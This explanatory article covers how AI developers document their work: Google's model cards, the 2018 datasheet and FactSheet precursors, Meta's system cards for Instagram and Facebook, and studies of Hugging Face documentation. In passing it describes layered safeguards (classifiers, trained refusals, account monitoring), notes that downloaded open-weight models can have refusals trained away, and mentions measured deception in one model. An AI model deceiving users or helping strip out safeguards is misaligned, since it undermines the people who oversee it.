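# Model cards and system cards: how AI developers document models and deployed systems

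## What is the difference between documenting a model and documenting a system?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use model cards and system cards to describe what they have built. A model card describes a trained model's purpose, training, test results and known limits. A system card describes a working service, including the model and the filters, rules and monitoring around it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), from Google, proposed the model card. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Procope, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), from Meta, introduced the system card to describe products that run on many models at once. OpenAI then used the name "system card" for a rather different kind of document, which it published with its image generator DALL·E 2 and its language model GPT-4.

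### Models, weights and systems

A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs, for instance a question into an answer. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. During training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, which specifies how the units connect, can run or alter the model.

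A model needs other software to feed it inputs and pass on its results. A system is one or more models together with the software, filters, instructions, policies and people that turn them into a working service.

Lawyers and engineers have not always agreed on where a model ends and a system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" from regulation, technical standards and academic papers. They propose drawing the boundary at training, so that the model consists of the trained numbers, or weights, and their architecture. The user's question, the developer's standing instructions, the setting that controls how random the answers are and any database the service consults are outside the model. This rule is harder to apply to filters, because many are themselves trained programs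 with their own weights. It seems simplest to treat such a filter as a second, smaller model inside the same system.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are programs in which a model plans and uses tools to pursue a goal. By this reasoning, an agent usually counts as a system with a model inside it, because it usually has an interface.

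Deployment means making a system available to particular users under particular terms. The users may be the public, a few chosen customers or the developer's own staff. Many developers keep their weights private and offer only a served model, which customers use through the developer's app or programming interface (API). Others publish the weights for anyone to download. The people who download such an open-weight model build and control the systems around it.

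### One request, from question to answer

Suppose the owner of a home router asks a chatbot: "The maker of my router has announced a security flaw. How serious is it, and how would an attacker use it?" A worried owner could reasonably ask this, but the answer could also help an attacker, and a good answer needs recent news. Depending on the service, a request like this can pass through most of the parts a developer adds to a model.

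The owner first signs in to an account, which links the request to a customer who has accepted a usage policy, the developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses. The chat interface sends the text to the company's servers, where a classifier may check it. A classifier is a separate program that labels a request or an answer, for instance as dangerous, so that the service can block or reroute it. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*. These classifiers might well flag the router question as a cybersecurity request.

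If the request goes through, software combines it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company wrote and the user normally doesn't see, and sends the combined text to the model. The model's weights contain nothing about last week's news, so its first output may be a call to a web search tool. The tool, a separate piece of software, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then produces an answer.

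Training also shapes that answer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so the owner may get a clear explanation of the flaw but a refusal to write the attack. This refusal is a model-level safeguard, a protection trained into the weights.

Another classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. The company may also log the exchange, search its logs for patterns of abuse and close the accounts responsible. Classifiers, account monitoring, access rules and usage policies are all system-level safeguards because they work from outside the weights. In 2026, writing about preparing its Astra model for release, OpenAI described safeguards at both the model and system levels: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and then "offline detection and threat disruption". Some of its classifiers use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing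 a request. These classifiers are still separate programs, and Sun and colleagues do not count activations as part of the model either, because activations vanish once the calculation is over.

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Which safeguards still apply after release depends on how the developer releases the model. An open-weight model comes with trained refusals, but anyone who downloads it can remove them with further training. The developer's account monitoring doesn't cover downloaded copies, and the developer can't recall the weights.

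### Same weights, different products

Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. A configuration is a set of weights combined with a set of safeguards, and these two have the same weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend critical software, and released Fable 5 to the general public with additional safeguards against misuse.

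If a user asks both products the router question, Mythos 5 may answer it. In Fable 5, a classifier may flag it. Depending on the settings, Fable 5 then either refuses or passes the question to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notifies the user. The Fable 5 product can therefore use two large language models as well as its classifiers. This affected its test results in a way that nobody could have predicted from a description of the shared weights. Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers weren't triggered, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they were.

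Some findings carry over from one configuration to the other. Anthropic measured a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping with misuse, in Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. This is an inference rather than a second measurement, but it is reasonable for behaviour that the extra safeguards don't affect.

A product may also contain several models for reasons unrelated to safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combined several models of different sizes and abilities with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

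The distinction has already mattered in court. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that its capacity for sexual content came from that model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked at the developers' own changes to the system prompts, safety settings and interaction design. Even a complete document about the underlying model would not have covered most of those changes.

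In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, in part because OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and rights for users, but did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the disputed data. The order applied to the service, but the data had already affected the model's weights. Sun and colleagues would sort such disputes by when the data is used, so a dispute over training data concerns the model, while one over data that a service looks up while running concerns the system.

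### Why anyone wanted documentation

The demand for documents of this kind predates chatbots. In the late 2010s companies were selling models that recognised faces, screened job applicants or scored defendants, and buyers had little information about them. Mitchell and colleagues observed that systematic errors in such products were discovered only after the models were in use and the people they had harmed spoke up. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her own face. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 33% of the time on darker-skinned women, a gap that an overall accuracy figure can hide. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) later used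 this result to argue for better records.

There was also a commercial reason. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that most people who build AI services are data scientists and most who buy them are software developers, so buyers often lack the knowledge to judge what they are buying. Partnership on AI's *Suggested Documentation Sections for Models* argues that the public is also owed an explanation where models influence bail, public benefits or insurance premiums. It warns that a company can bury the important facts under many minor ones, or write documentation as unreadable as its terms of service.

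### The precursors of 2018

Four proposals appeared in 2018, each with a format borrowed from an older field. Three dealt with data, on the reasoning that a model inherits the faults of its training examples.

Gebru and colleagues took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Theirs is a list of questions about a dataset: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process, because they wanted the creators to think as they answered. The comparison with electronics is also relevant to systems, because small variations in a component that are harmless when it is tested alone can have serious consequences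 in the finished device.

Data statements are narrower and cover only language datasets. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, followed psychology and medicine, where researchers must describe the people they study. A data statement describes the variety of language, the speakers, the people who labelled the data, and the situation in which the speech or writing took place. It has a long form and a 60-to-100-word summary for later papers that reuse the data. Surveys of two natural language processing conferences had found that the language under study was not even named in between 33% and 81% of papers, and it always appeared to be English.

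The dataset nutrition label copies the "Nutrition Facts" panel that US law has required on many foods since the 1990s. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), Holland, Hosny and colleagues built a prototype with seven modules, ranging from basic facts and origins to statistics and comparisons with outside sources such as the census. Only the basic facts module is compulsory. Ideally, software can generate some of the others, an approach that Gebru and colleagues had rejected for datasheets. The prototype handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows, far less data than a modern language model is trained on.

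IBM's FactSheets went further and covered a whole AI service. Arnold and colleagues gave the example of a service that translates speech in one language into speech in another. The customer sees a single product, but inside it one model recognises the words, another translates them and another produces the voice. They argued for documenting the whole service because safe components can make up an unsafe system, and engineers can sometimes build a safe system out of unsafe components. A FactSheet would state the service's intended use, the data and methods used to test it, any known bias, its resistance to attack and when its models were last updated. Any change to the service would call for a new version of the FactSheet.

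The FactSheet format came from the supplier's declaration of conformity, common in telecommunications and transport, in which a manufacturer assures in writing that its product meets a standard. The manufacturer runs the tests itself rather than having an outside body certify the product. AI services had no settled standard to conform to, which weakened the analogy. Arnold and colleagues worried that suppliers would pick flattering test conditions, and wanted common rules for metrics and testing. They also accepted that suppliers might withhold details for competitive reasons. The two sample FactSheets in their paper describe fictitious services, so they could not show how much a real company would disclose.

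FactSheets, which proposed documenting a whole service, first appeared in August 2018, shortly before the model card paper. Model cards caught on first, however, and the name "system card" came later.

Model cards and system cards can be compared on weights, safeguards and deployment. Comparing weights means looking at how much a developer discloses about the trained model, including its architecture, its training data and the exact version tested. For safeguards, a reader needs to know which protections are in the weights, which are outside them, and whether the protections were switched on during testing. Comparing deployment means looking at who may use the system, on what terms, and whether the card also covers products that other companies build on it.

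## What did the 2019 model card ask developers to report?

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one or two pages divided into nine sections. They expected software engineers to use the card to design products around the model, companies to use it to decide whether to adopt the model, and policymakers to use it to learn how the model might fail people. They also thought that people subject to a model without having agreed to it might use the card to seek a remedy.

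### The nine sections

The model details section lists the model's developer, development date, version, type and an address for questions. Readers can use the developer's name to check for conflicts of interest, the version to tell which known bugs apply, and the type to work out which assumptions the design involves.

In the intended use section, developers list the tasks and users they had in mind and the uses they consider out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope list on warning labels on food and toys. A developer might write that a model works only on black-and-white images and point people with colour images to a different one.

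The factors section covers anything that might affect how well the model works. This could be the age, sex or skin type of the people in the data, the camera or microphone that recorded the input, or surroundings such as poor light. Developers list the factors they think matter, then the ones they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. This is perhaps the most useful prompt in the template, because developers who answer it honestly have to disclose what they didn't test.

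In the metrics section, developers explain how they measured performance, why they chose those measures and how uncertain the results are. People can reasonably disagree about the choice of measures, since the operator of a surveillance system may mostly want it to miss nobody, while the people under surveillance mostly want it to raise no false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all the error rates and stating which ones the developers prioritized. Developers report the results in the quantitative analyses section, first for each factor and then for combinations of factors.

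The card has two sections on data. In the one on evaluation data, developers name the test datasets, explain why they chose them and describe how they prepared them. Some of these datasets should be public, so that other people can run the same tests, and some should contain hard cases. For example, if a company plans to use a model in a workplace where the staff are similar, a second test set might include children, elderly people and others from outside that workforce.

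Ideally, the training data section would be as detailed as the evaluation data section, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this "may not be possible to provide in practice", since the data may be proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement. In that case, they ask only for basic details, such as how the data is distributed over the relevant groups. They also let developers leave proprietary training techniques out of the model details section. A developer can therefore follow the template and still disclose very little about how it trained the model.

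In the ethical considerations section, developers state whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could inform decisions about matters such as health or safety, and what harm it might do, to whom, and how likely that harm is. If they can't determine the risks, they should say so and state that they considered them. The caveats and recommendations section covers any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data.

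### Testing group by group

Disaggregated evaluation, which means calculating a model's score separately for each group, is central to the 2019 proposal. Suppose a classifier is right about 98% of 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 70% of 100 photographs of darker-skinned people. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%, and a reader who saw only that figure would miss the much lower accuracy for darker-skinned people.

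Other industries had been slow to learn this. Crash testers began using dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs that companies had tested only on men led to overdoses in women.

Separate results for each sex and each race can miss a problem that affects one combination of the two. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma Degraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company had hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so neither job was open to Black women. Intersectional evaluation reports results for combinations, such as Black women or older men,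 to detect this kind of failure.

Dividing the data into more groups leaves fewer examples in each and makes the results less certain, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want developers to report confidence intervals. Comparing groups also requires someone to label people's race or gender, which are sensitive categories. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people have chosen for themselves or, failing that, labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

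### A card for a smile detector

One of the paper's two complete cards is for a classifier that detects whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto developed it in 2018 and trained it on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. The classifier is intended for putting cartoon smiles on pictures, describing images to blind people and finding the smiling photos in a collection. The card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how the faces looked.

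The developers measured four kinds of error.

| Error rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of unsmiling faces that the classifier labels "smiling" |
| False negative rate | Share of smiling faces that it labels "not smiling" |
| False discovery rate | Share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong |
| False omission rate | Share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong |

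All four rates were between 4% and 14%, but they varied by age and gender. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, meaning that a larger share of the older men labelled as smiling were not smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the classifier missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience.

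An example with invented numbers shows why "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asked for several error rates. The classifier labels the faces of 100 older men, 20 of them smiling, and 100 young women, 70 of them smiling. In both groups, it gets 10% of the smiling faces and 10% of the unsmiling faces wrong. It correctly labels 18 men as smiling and wrongly labels 8, so 31% of its "smiling" labels for men are wrong. It correctly labels 63 women as smiling and wrongly labels 3, so fewer than 5% of its "smiling" labels for women are wrong. A "smiling" label is therefore much less reliable for the men, even though both groups have the same false positive and false negative rates. Those equal rates satisfy a formal definition of fairness called equality of odds.

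The card lists race, skin type, camera and lighting as factors that probably matter, but it gives results only for gender and age because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the others. The results therefore could not have revealed the kind of failure that Buolamwini had found in commercial systems, and the caveats section lists the missing race and skin type data as a limitation. The test photographs also came from the same dataset as the training photographs, so the results don't show how well the classifier would work on ordinary people's snapshots.

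### A card for a toxicity classifier

The other card covers Perspective API, a product from Google's Jigsaw unit that was already in use. It estimates how likely people are to perceive a comment as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw intended it to help human moderators, give feedback to people writing comments and let readers control what they see. The card rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about individuals.

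The groups in this case are the identities that a comment mentions. The test set consists of artificial sentences, made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates. Real comments are less suitable because some groups receive a disproportionate amount of abuse. With templates, testers can make sure that each group appears in both toxic and harmless sentences.

The card's metric is pinned AUC. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. For pinned AUC, testers mix comments about one group with comments about other groups. A classifier that scores every comment containing the word "gay" too high may still rank those comments correctly against each other, so an ordinary AUC for that group alone would look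 good. In the mixed set, harmless comments about gay people outrank toxic comments about others, which lowers the AUC.

Version 1 of the classifier did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already noticed. After Jigsaw worked to reduce the bias, version 5 gave more even results. The card shows both versions, and Mitchell and colleagues cite the difference as a reason to update a model's card with every release. The card describes the training data as proprietary, but states that it includes comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labeled by crowd workers.

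### What the template takes for granted

Both examples are narrow classifiers, and the template fits them well. It is designed for one model per card, which Meta's researchers later criticised, and for developers who can say what their model is for. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the use as broadly as they like but expect them to choose factors and metrics to suit it, which becomes harder as the use becomes vaguer. One or two pages are enough for a smile detector with four error rates and a handful of groups, but would be too short for a chatbot that people consult about medicine, law and computer code.

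The template is also written for finished models that are released with their cards. Mitchell and colleagues intended the card to follow a careful review in which the developer found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. The card has no section for that review, so readers see the test results but not why the developer decided to release the model.

The template's only prompt about safeguards, under ethical considerations, covers the mitigation strategies that developers used "during model development". Jigsaw's work on the bias in its classifier fits there. The template has no place for monitoring, rules about who may use the model, or changes to the surrounding service after release. A new version of the model requires a new card, but a company that keeps the same weights and relaxes its filters or opens the service to new customers doesn't have to update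 the card. IBM's FactSheets, by contrast, called for a new version of the factsheet after any change to the service. In the case of the toxicity card, Jigsaw's customers decide whether to use Perspective for fully automated moderation, and the template has no prompt about whether Jigsaw checks.

Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. They thought the format was unlikely to become standardised enough soon to prevent misleading cards, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

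### How the form spread

Google, which proposed model cards, was also an early user of them. It published cards for the computer vision models in its MediaPipe project and for the face and object detection services it sold through Google Cloud, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Model Card Toolkit to promote AI model transparency*. Preparing the cards was slow, so Fang and Miao (2020) presented software to speed it up in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*. The toolkit automatically fills in performance statistics and the make-up of the data from training records. Developers still have to write the parts on intended use, limitations, trade-offs and ethics.

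OpenAI adopted the model card format for GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) credits Mitchell and colleagues and covers a family of four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights). OpenAI published it to give people a sense of the problems inherent in such models. The card lists AI researchers and practitioners as users, and likely secondary uses ranging from autocompletion to poetry, games and chatbots.

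OpenAI had trouble filling in the rest of the card for a model this general. It did not support any use that requires the text to be true, since GPT-2 doesn't distinguish fact from fiction. It also recommended against using the model in systems that interact with people unless downstream deployers, the organisations that build products on someone else's model, first studied the biases relevant to their own use. This left much of the evaluation to the deployers. OpenAI also admitted that it was hard to know which tests could fully measure what GPT-2 can do. The card ends with OpenAI's research on a detector, a separate program that recognised GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy. The 2019 template had no section for protections outside the model, such as this detector.

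OpenAI's repository for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, also contains a model card, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GPT-3*, a catalogue entry for a copy of the repository. The other files are text samples, test data and statistics. None contains the model's weights, so readers could not download the model that the card described. OpenAI went on to write model cards for a summarisation model in September 2020 and, in January 2022, for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained further to follow instructions.

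Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model, hosts more model cards than any other site. Every model there has a landing page that shows the uploader's description under the label "Model Card". Nobody checks the content or structure of these descriptions at publication, as Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) note in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. Hugging Face offers a template that separates direct use of a model from downstream use, where someone trains it further or builds it into an application. The downstream section is optional. If an uploader leaves a prompt unanswered, the page shows "More Information Needed".

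### How much of the card do developers fill in?

Bhat and colleagues manually compared public cards from Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and commercial providers with the 2019 proposal. Their Hugging Face sample had 50 models with more than 5,000 downloads a month. They found that most development teams did not provide meaningful and comprehensive documentation, even when they called it a model card. The cards gave especially little information about how the developers had collected their data, what the test statistics meant and how they had measured ethical issues.

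In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined far more cards. They found cards in 32,111 of the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022, or about 43%. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used an automated keyword search to identify the sections in each card.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
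|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search can't tell a good section from a poor one, so these figures probably make the cards look better than they are. The average card was 191 words long. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, or about 4% of all cards, and those results tended to be averages over a whole test set. Disaggregated evaluation, the main purpose of the original proposal, had mostly disappeared. Liang and colleagues don't list a factors section among those they describe as conventional on Hugging Face.

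Developers seem to fill in the sections that take the least effort. About 85% of the environmental impact sections were standard text from tools that build a model and write part of its card. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

Newer figures are not much better. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered the 97,940 of 2.9 million public Hugging Face models that had more than 100 downloads. It used a program to extract their documentation into a standard machine-readable inventory. The program found a licence for 73% of the models, training or other datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. It found no intended use, ethical considerations or performance metrics for any model. Other researchers have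 found such content in many model cards, so the zeros can't be accurate and probably reflect limits in what the program could extract. Those limits may also partly explain the low figures for limitations and safety.

Better-known models have better cards. Erfan and colleagues found limitations listed for 49% of models that had both a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models that had neither. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards and found the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in over 90% of them, but out-of-scope uses in only roughly 60%. These rates are far higher than those Liang and colleagues found, but the raters chose the 100 cards for variety, so the sample may not resemble the millions of other cards.

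Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card makes a model more popular, which would give developers a reason to write one. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, no more than in the comparison group, possibly because the weeks after the change included Thanksgiving. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.6% to 47.5%. The effect on downloads remains uncertain because the batches were small and their results were so different. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, which is hardly enough time to test a model on new groups of people.

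## Why did Meta propose system cards in 2022?

A model card describes one model, but no single model decides which posts a person sees on Instagram. In a short paper published on 22 February 2022, Procope and colleagues at Meta, which owns Instagram, proposed the system card to explain products like this. The next day, Meta presented the idea to the public in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), along with a pilot card for the Instagram feed.

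Instagram's engineers were already using model cards, but only internally. *Equity updates* (Brooks, Houston and Wadsworth, 2021) described these cards as a questionnaire that makes teams consider possible harm to particular communities before they introduce a new model. For example, before the 2020 US election, teams used them to check that temporary measures against misinformation and violent content did not affect any one community disproportionately. According to Facebook (2021), the cards also included an assessment of each model's bias.

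Meta was also under political pressure to explain itself to outsiders. Popular Science's *Meta's new 'system cards' make Instagram's AI algorithm a little less mysterious* linked the pilot to months of scrutiny in Washington. In November 2021, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would make platforms offer a version of their service that doesn't use personal data to select content. A Senate bill from February 2022 would press social media companies to report on their algorithms to consumer protection agencies. Meta did not mention these bills in its post and said its aim was to help people understand how AI shapes what they see.

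### Many models, one feed

Procope and colleagues argued that a card for each model leaves out how the parts of a product work together. A ranking system uses many models, each trained on its own data, as well as ordinary software and human reviewers. One model may take another's output as its input, or engineers may build a new model by training an existing one further. An error in the earlier model can then affect the later one, and someone who reads only the later model's card may be unable to trace it.

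Meta gave the example of a classifier that predicts what is in an image. One system uses it to help flag harmful content, and another uses it to help choose posts that a person might like. Suppose the classifier sometimes mistakes a toy gun for a real one. The first system could then remove someone's post by mistake, while the second might only show someone a photo that doesn't interest them. The classifier's model card would give the same error rate in both cases.

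Outside experts whom Meta consulted also stressed the need to look beyond the individual model to how a product or another model uses its output, what the company does as a result and how this affects different groups of people. IBM's FactSheets had already covered whole services, but Meta's researchers wanted a card that ordinary users could follow too.

### The proposed card

A system card would open with an overview page that gives the system's purpose, authors and current version, along with a diagram of the components and how they connect. Machine-learning systems have no standard diagrams like those for conventional software, and existing tools mostly draw the inside of a single model. Procope and colleagues therefore drew their own diagram of a fictional ranking system, in which different components process the text, images and video in a post and the system combines their results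 into a final ranking.

The reader could open each component in the diagram to see its details. For a model, this would be its model card, so the proposal adds to model cards rather than replacing them. For other components, such as human review, the reader would see a summary of the component's performance.

The card could also include a walkthrough that follows a real input through the system step by step. Readers might be able to change the input, for instance by replacing one word in a post, and see whether the post's ranking changes. This is the most ambitious part of the proposal because it would let readers look for problems that the card does not report.

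### The Instagram pilot

Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card* explains the feed in seven steps:

1. The system gathers posts from the accounts a person follows, leaving out advertisements, and removes those that break Instagram's rules.
2. It predicts how likely the person is to like, save or tap each post, or to watch it if it is a video. The prediction uses facts about the post and about the person's past contact with its author.
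3. It combines these probabilities into one score per post, using the same formula for everyone.
4. It does the same for videos, shopping posts and other types of post, then adjusts the scores so that no type dominates.
5. It demotes posts that outside fact-checkers have identified as misinformation, and posts from accounts that have repeatedly shared misinformation.
6. It applies rules for variety, such as a limit of three posts in a row from the same account.
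7. It puts the posts together and delivers the feed.

A card for the prediction model alone would not explain the feed, because the third step also affects the order of posts. In an invented example, the model gives post A a 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a save, and gives post B a 10% chance of each. If likes and saves count equally, A scores 32 and B scores 20, so A comes first. If a save counts five times as much as a like, A scores 40 and B scores 60, so B comes first. The model and its predictions are the same in both cases, and only the weights chosen by Instagram's staff differ. Readers of the pilot card learn that Instagram counts some actions more heavily than others, but not how much each one counts.

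Meta labels only one of the nine components in the card's diagram a model, and the others systems, actions or rules. This supports the argument that much of a ranking system lies outside its models. But Meta explains each component in only a sentence or so, with no model card or measure of performance. The image classifier in Meta's own example would probably belong to the filtering system, which the card describes only as removing content that violates the company's standards. Readers can't tell how often that system removes harmless posts or misses harmful ones.

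The walkthrough is also more modest than the one in the paper. Readers choose one of three made-up users, rank some posts for that user and compare their ranking with what the system might predict. The exercise teaches the principle well enough, but readers can't use it to test the real system.

### Automation, maintenance and security

Procope and colleagues expected three main difficulties. The first was the amount of manual work, because someone with expertise has to draw the diagram, build the demonstration and simplify technical material without getting it wrong. They hoped to automate some of this, as Google had done for model cards.

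System cards were also hard to keep current, because engineers often retrain or replace the models in a system, and each change can make the card out of date. Meta added that it constantly tests new versions of its products on some users, so a card may not match what a particular reader sees. It suggested printing the date of the last update on each card. Readers can then see how old a card is, but not what has changed since.

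The security problem is harder to solve with better tools, because the more a card reveals about a system, the more it helps people who want to manipulate or reverse-engineer it. Procope and colleagues proposed giving different readers different levels of access. Some would get enough detail to judge whether the models were suitable, while users would learn which of their data the system uses, for what purpose and how to opt out. They did not specify who would decide what each group may see, and a company that sets the levels itself could cite security as a reason to withhold embarrassing information.

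### From one card to thirty

Meta's next card, the *Social Commerce System Card*, dates from November 2022. It describes a system that finds popular products in public posts and recommends similar ones for sale, sometimes with help from human editors. Like the pilot, it contains no performance figures.

In June 2023, Meta published many more cards, announced in *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023). Fourteen covered parts of Facebook and eight covered parts of Instagram, including search, notifications and suggested accounts. Each had an overview, an explanation of how the system works, instructions for customising it and a list of important predictions. Meta limited the list to the ten most important prediction models because it had learned that too much technical detail can make a system harder to understand.

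In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced a further level of detail for experts. He wrote that Meta had also published most of the types of signal, or input, that it used to rank posts from people's own networks on Facebook, and indicated how often it used them. It gave only some examples of the signals that help it find harmful content, so as not to help people evade its defences. This resembles the levels of access that Procope and colleagues had suggested, except that both levels were public and outside experts got no privileged view of the defences.

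By then Meta also had a legal reason to publish. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and The Express Tribune's *Meta's Facebook, Instagram to offer new tools* (2023) listed the 22 cards among Meta's measures to comply. The act also requires outside audits, but *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found the audit reports on Facebook's and Instagram's recommender controls nearly identical, although the two platforms differ. The auditors confirmed that users could find and change the settings, which is weak evidence that the settings work as a card describes. For YouTube, the same firm reported comparing the system's output before and after a change.

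In Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*, the journalist Casey Newton found little in the 2023 cards to surprise regular users of social media. But he noted that many of the predictions on the Instagram card concerned how long a person would keep looking at the feed. Clegg replied that Meta also surveys users and measures their longer-term satisfaction, and that the cards would look quite different if the company only wanted to keep people scrolling.

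The Mozilla Foundation's *This is not a system card* made more fundamental criticisms. It objected that the cards did not match the description in Meta's own technical paper and that the information was scattered over too many web pages for ordinary users. It also complained that Meta promised "relevant and valuable" content without defining those words, which in practice seemed to mean content that people were likely to engage with. The two complaints about form conflict, since including the component details in the original proposal would have made the cards even longer. The complaint about undefined goals is harder to answer, because users can't judge whether a system works well without knowing what it is meant to achieve.

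Meta still maintains its ranking cards. Its index, *Our approach to explaining ranking*, lists 30 systems, including Threads, Facebook Dating and the app store for its virtual reality headsets. Meta updated the *Facebook Feed AI system* card on 24 June 2026 and the *Instagram Feed AI system* card five days later. On Instagram, a small model first narrows the posts to about 700, and the system then calculates scores for about 500. The card lists ten predictions, including whether the first post will hold a person's attention for more than 10 seconds and whether it will keep them in the feed.

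Some of the detail is confusing, however. To predict whether someone will turn on a video's sound, the system supposedly uses "whether you turn the sound on while watching", which it can't know before it shows the video. Meta may have mixed up the information available during ranking with the outcomes the model learns from. The Facebook card lists "an embedding to represent the viewer" as a signal, but few ordinary users would know that an embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, in this case a person.

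### Cards for generative AI

In September 2023, Meta extended system cards to systems that generate text and images, as it announced in *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023). The text card, *AI systems that generate text*, follows a user's prompt through five steps, with a safety check before the language model responds and sometimes another afterwards. Readers can change highlighted words in a demonstration prompt and see how the response changes. This is closer to the walkthrough in the original paper than the Instagram exercise was.

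The card also warns users that the system may invent facts and may work less well in languages other than English. But it doesn't give the model's name or version, and it describes only the type of system that Meta "may" use. It contains no test results for the model or the safety mechanisms, so readers can't tell how well the filter it describes works.

Meta has not kept these cards as current as the ranking cards. The text card is still dated 27 September 2023. A third card, *Multimodal generative AI systems*, explains how products such as Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses combine photographs with spoken questions, and was last updated in December 2023. The descriptions are so general that much of their content may still be true. Meta's *System cards* page still links to the 2022 Instagram pilot, although a newer card describes the same feed.

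### A scorecard with the same name

In March 2022, a month after Meta's paper, two computer scientists at the University of Houston used the name "system card" for a very different document. Their paper, *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022), is about software that helps decide matters such as bail or credit. It contrasts modern systems with a scoring method that prosecutors in Harris County, Texas, developed in 1978 to decide whether to hold defendants in jail before trial. That method consisted of seven questions, so a defendant could understand the score and challenge it, but a model that uses hundreds of features is much harder to challenge.

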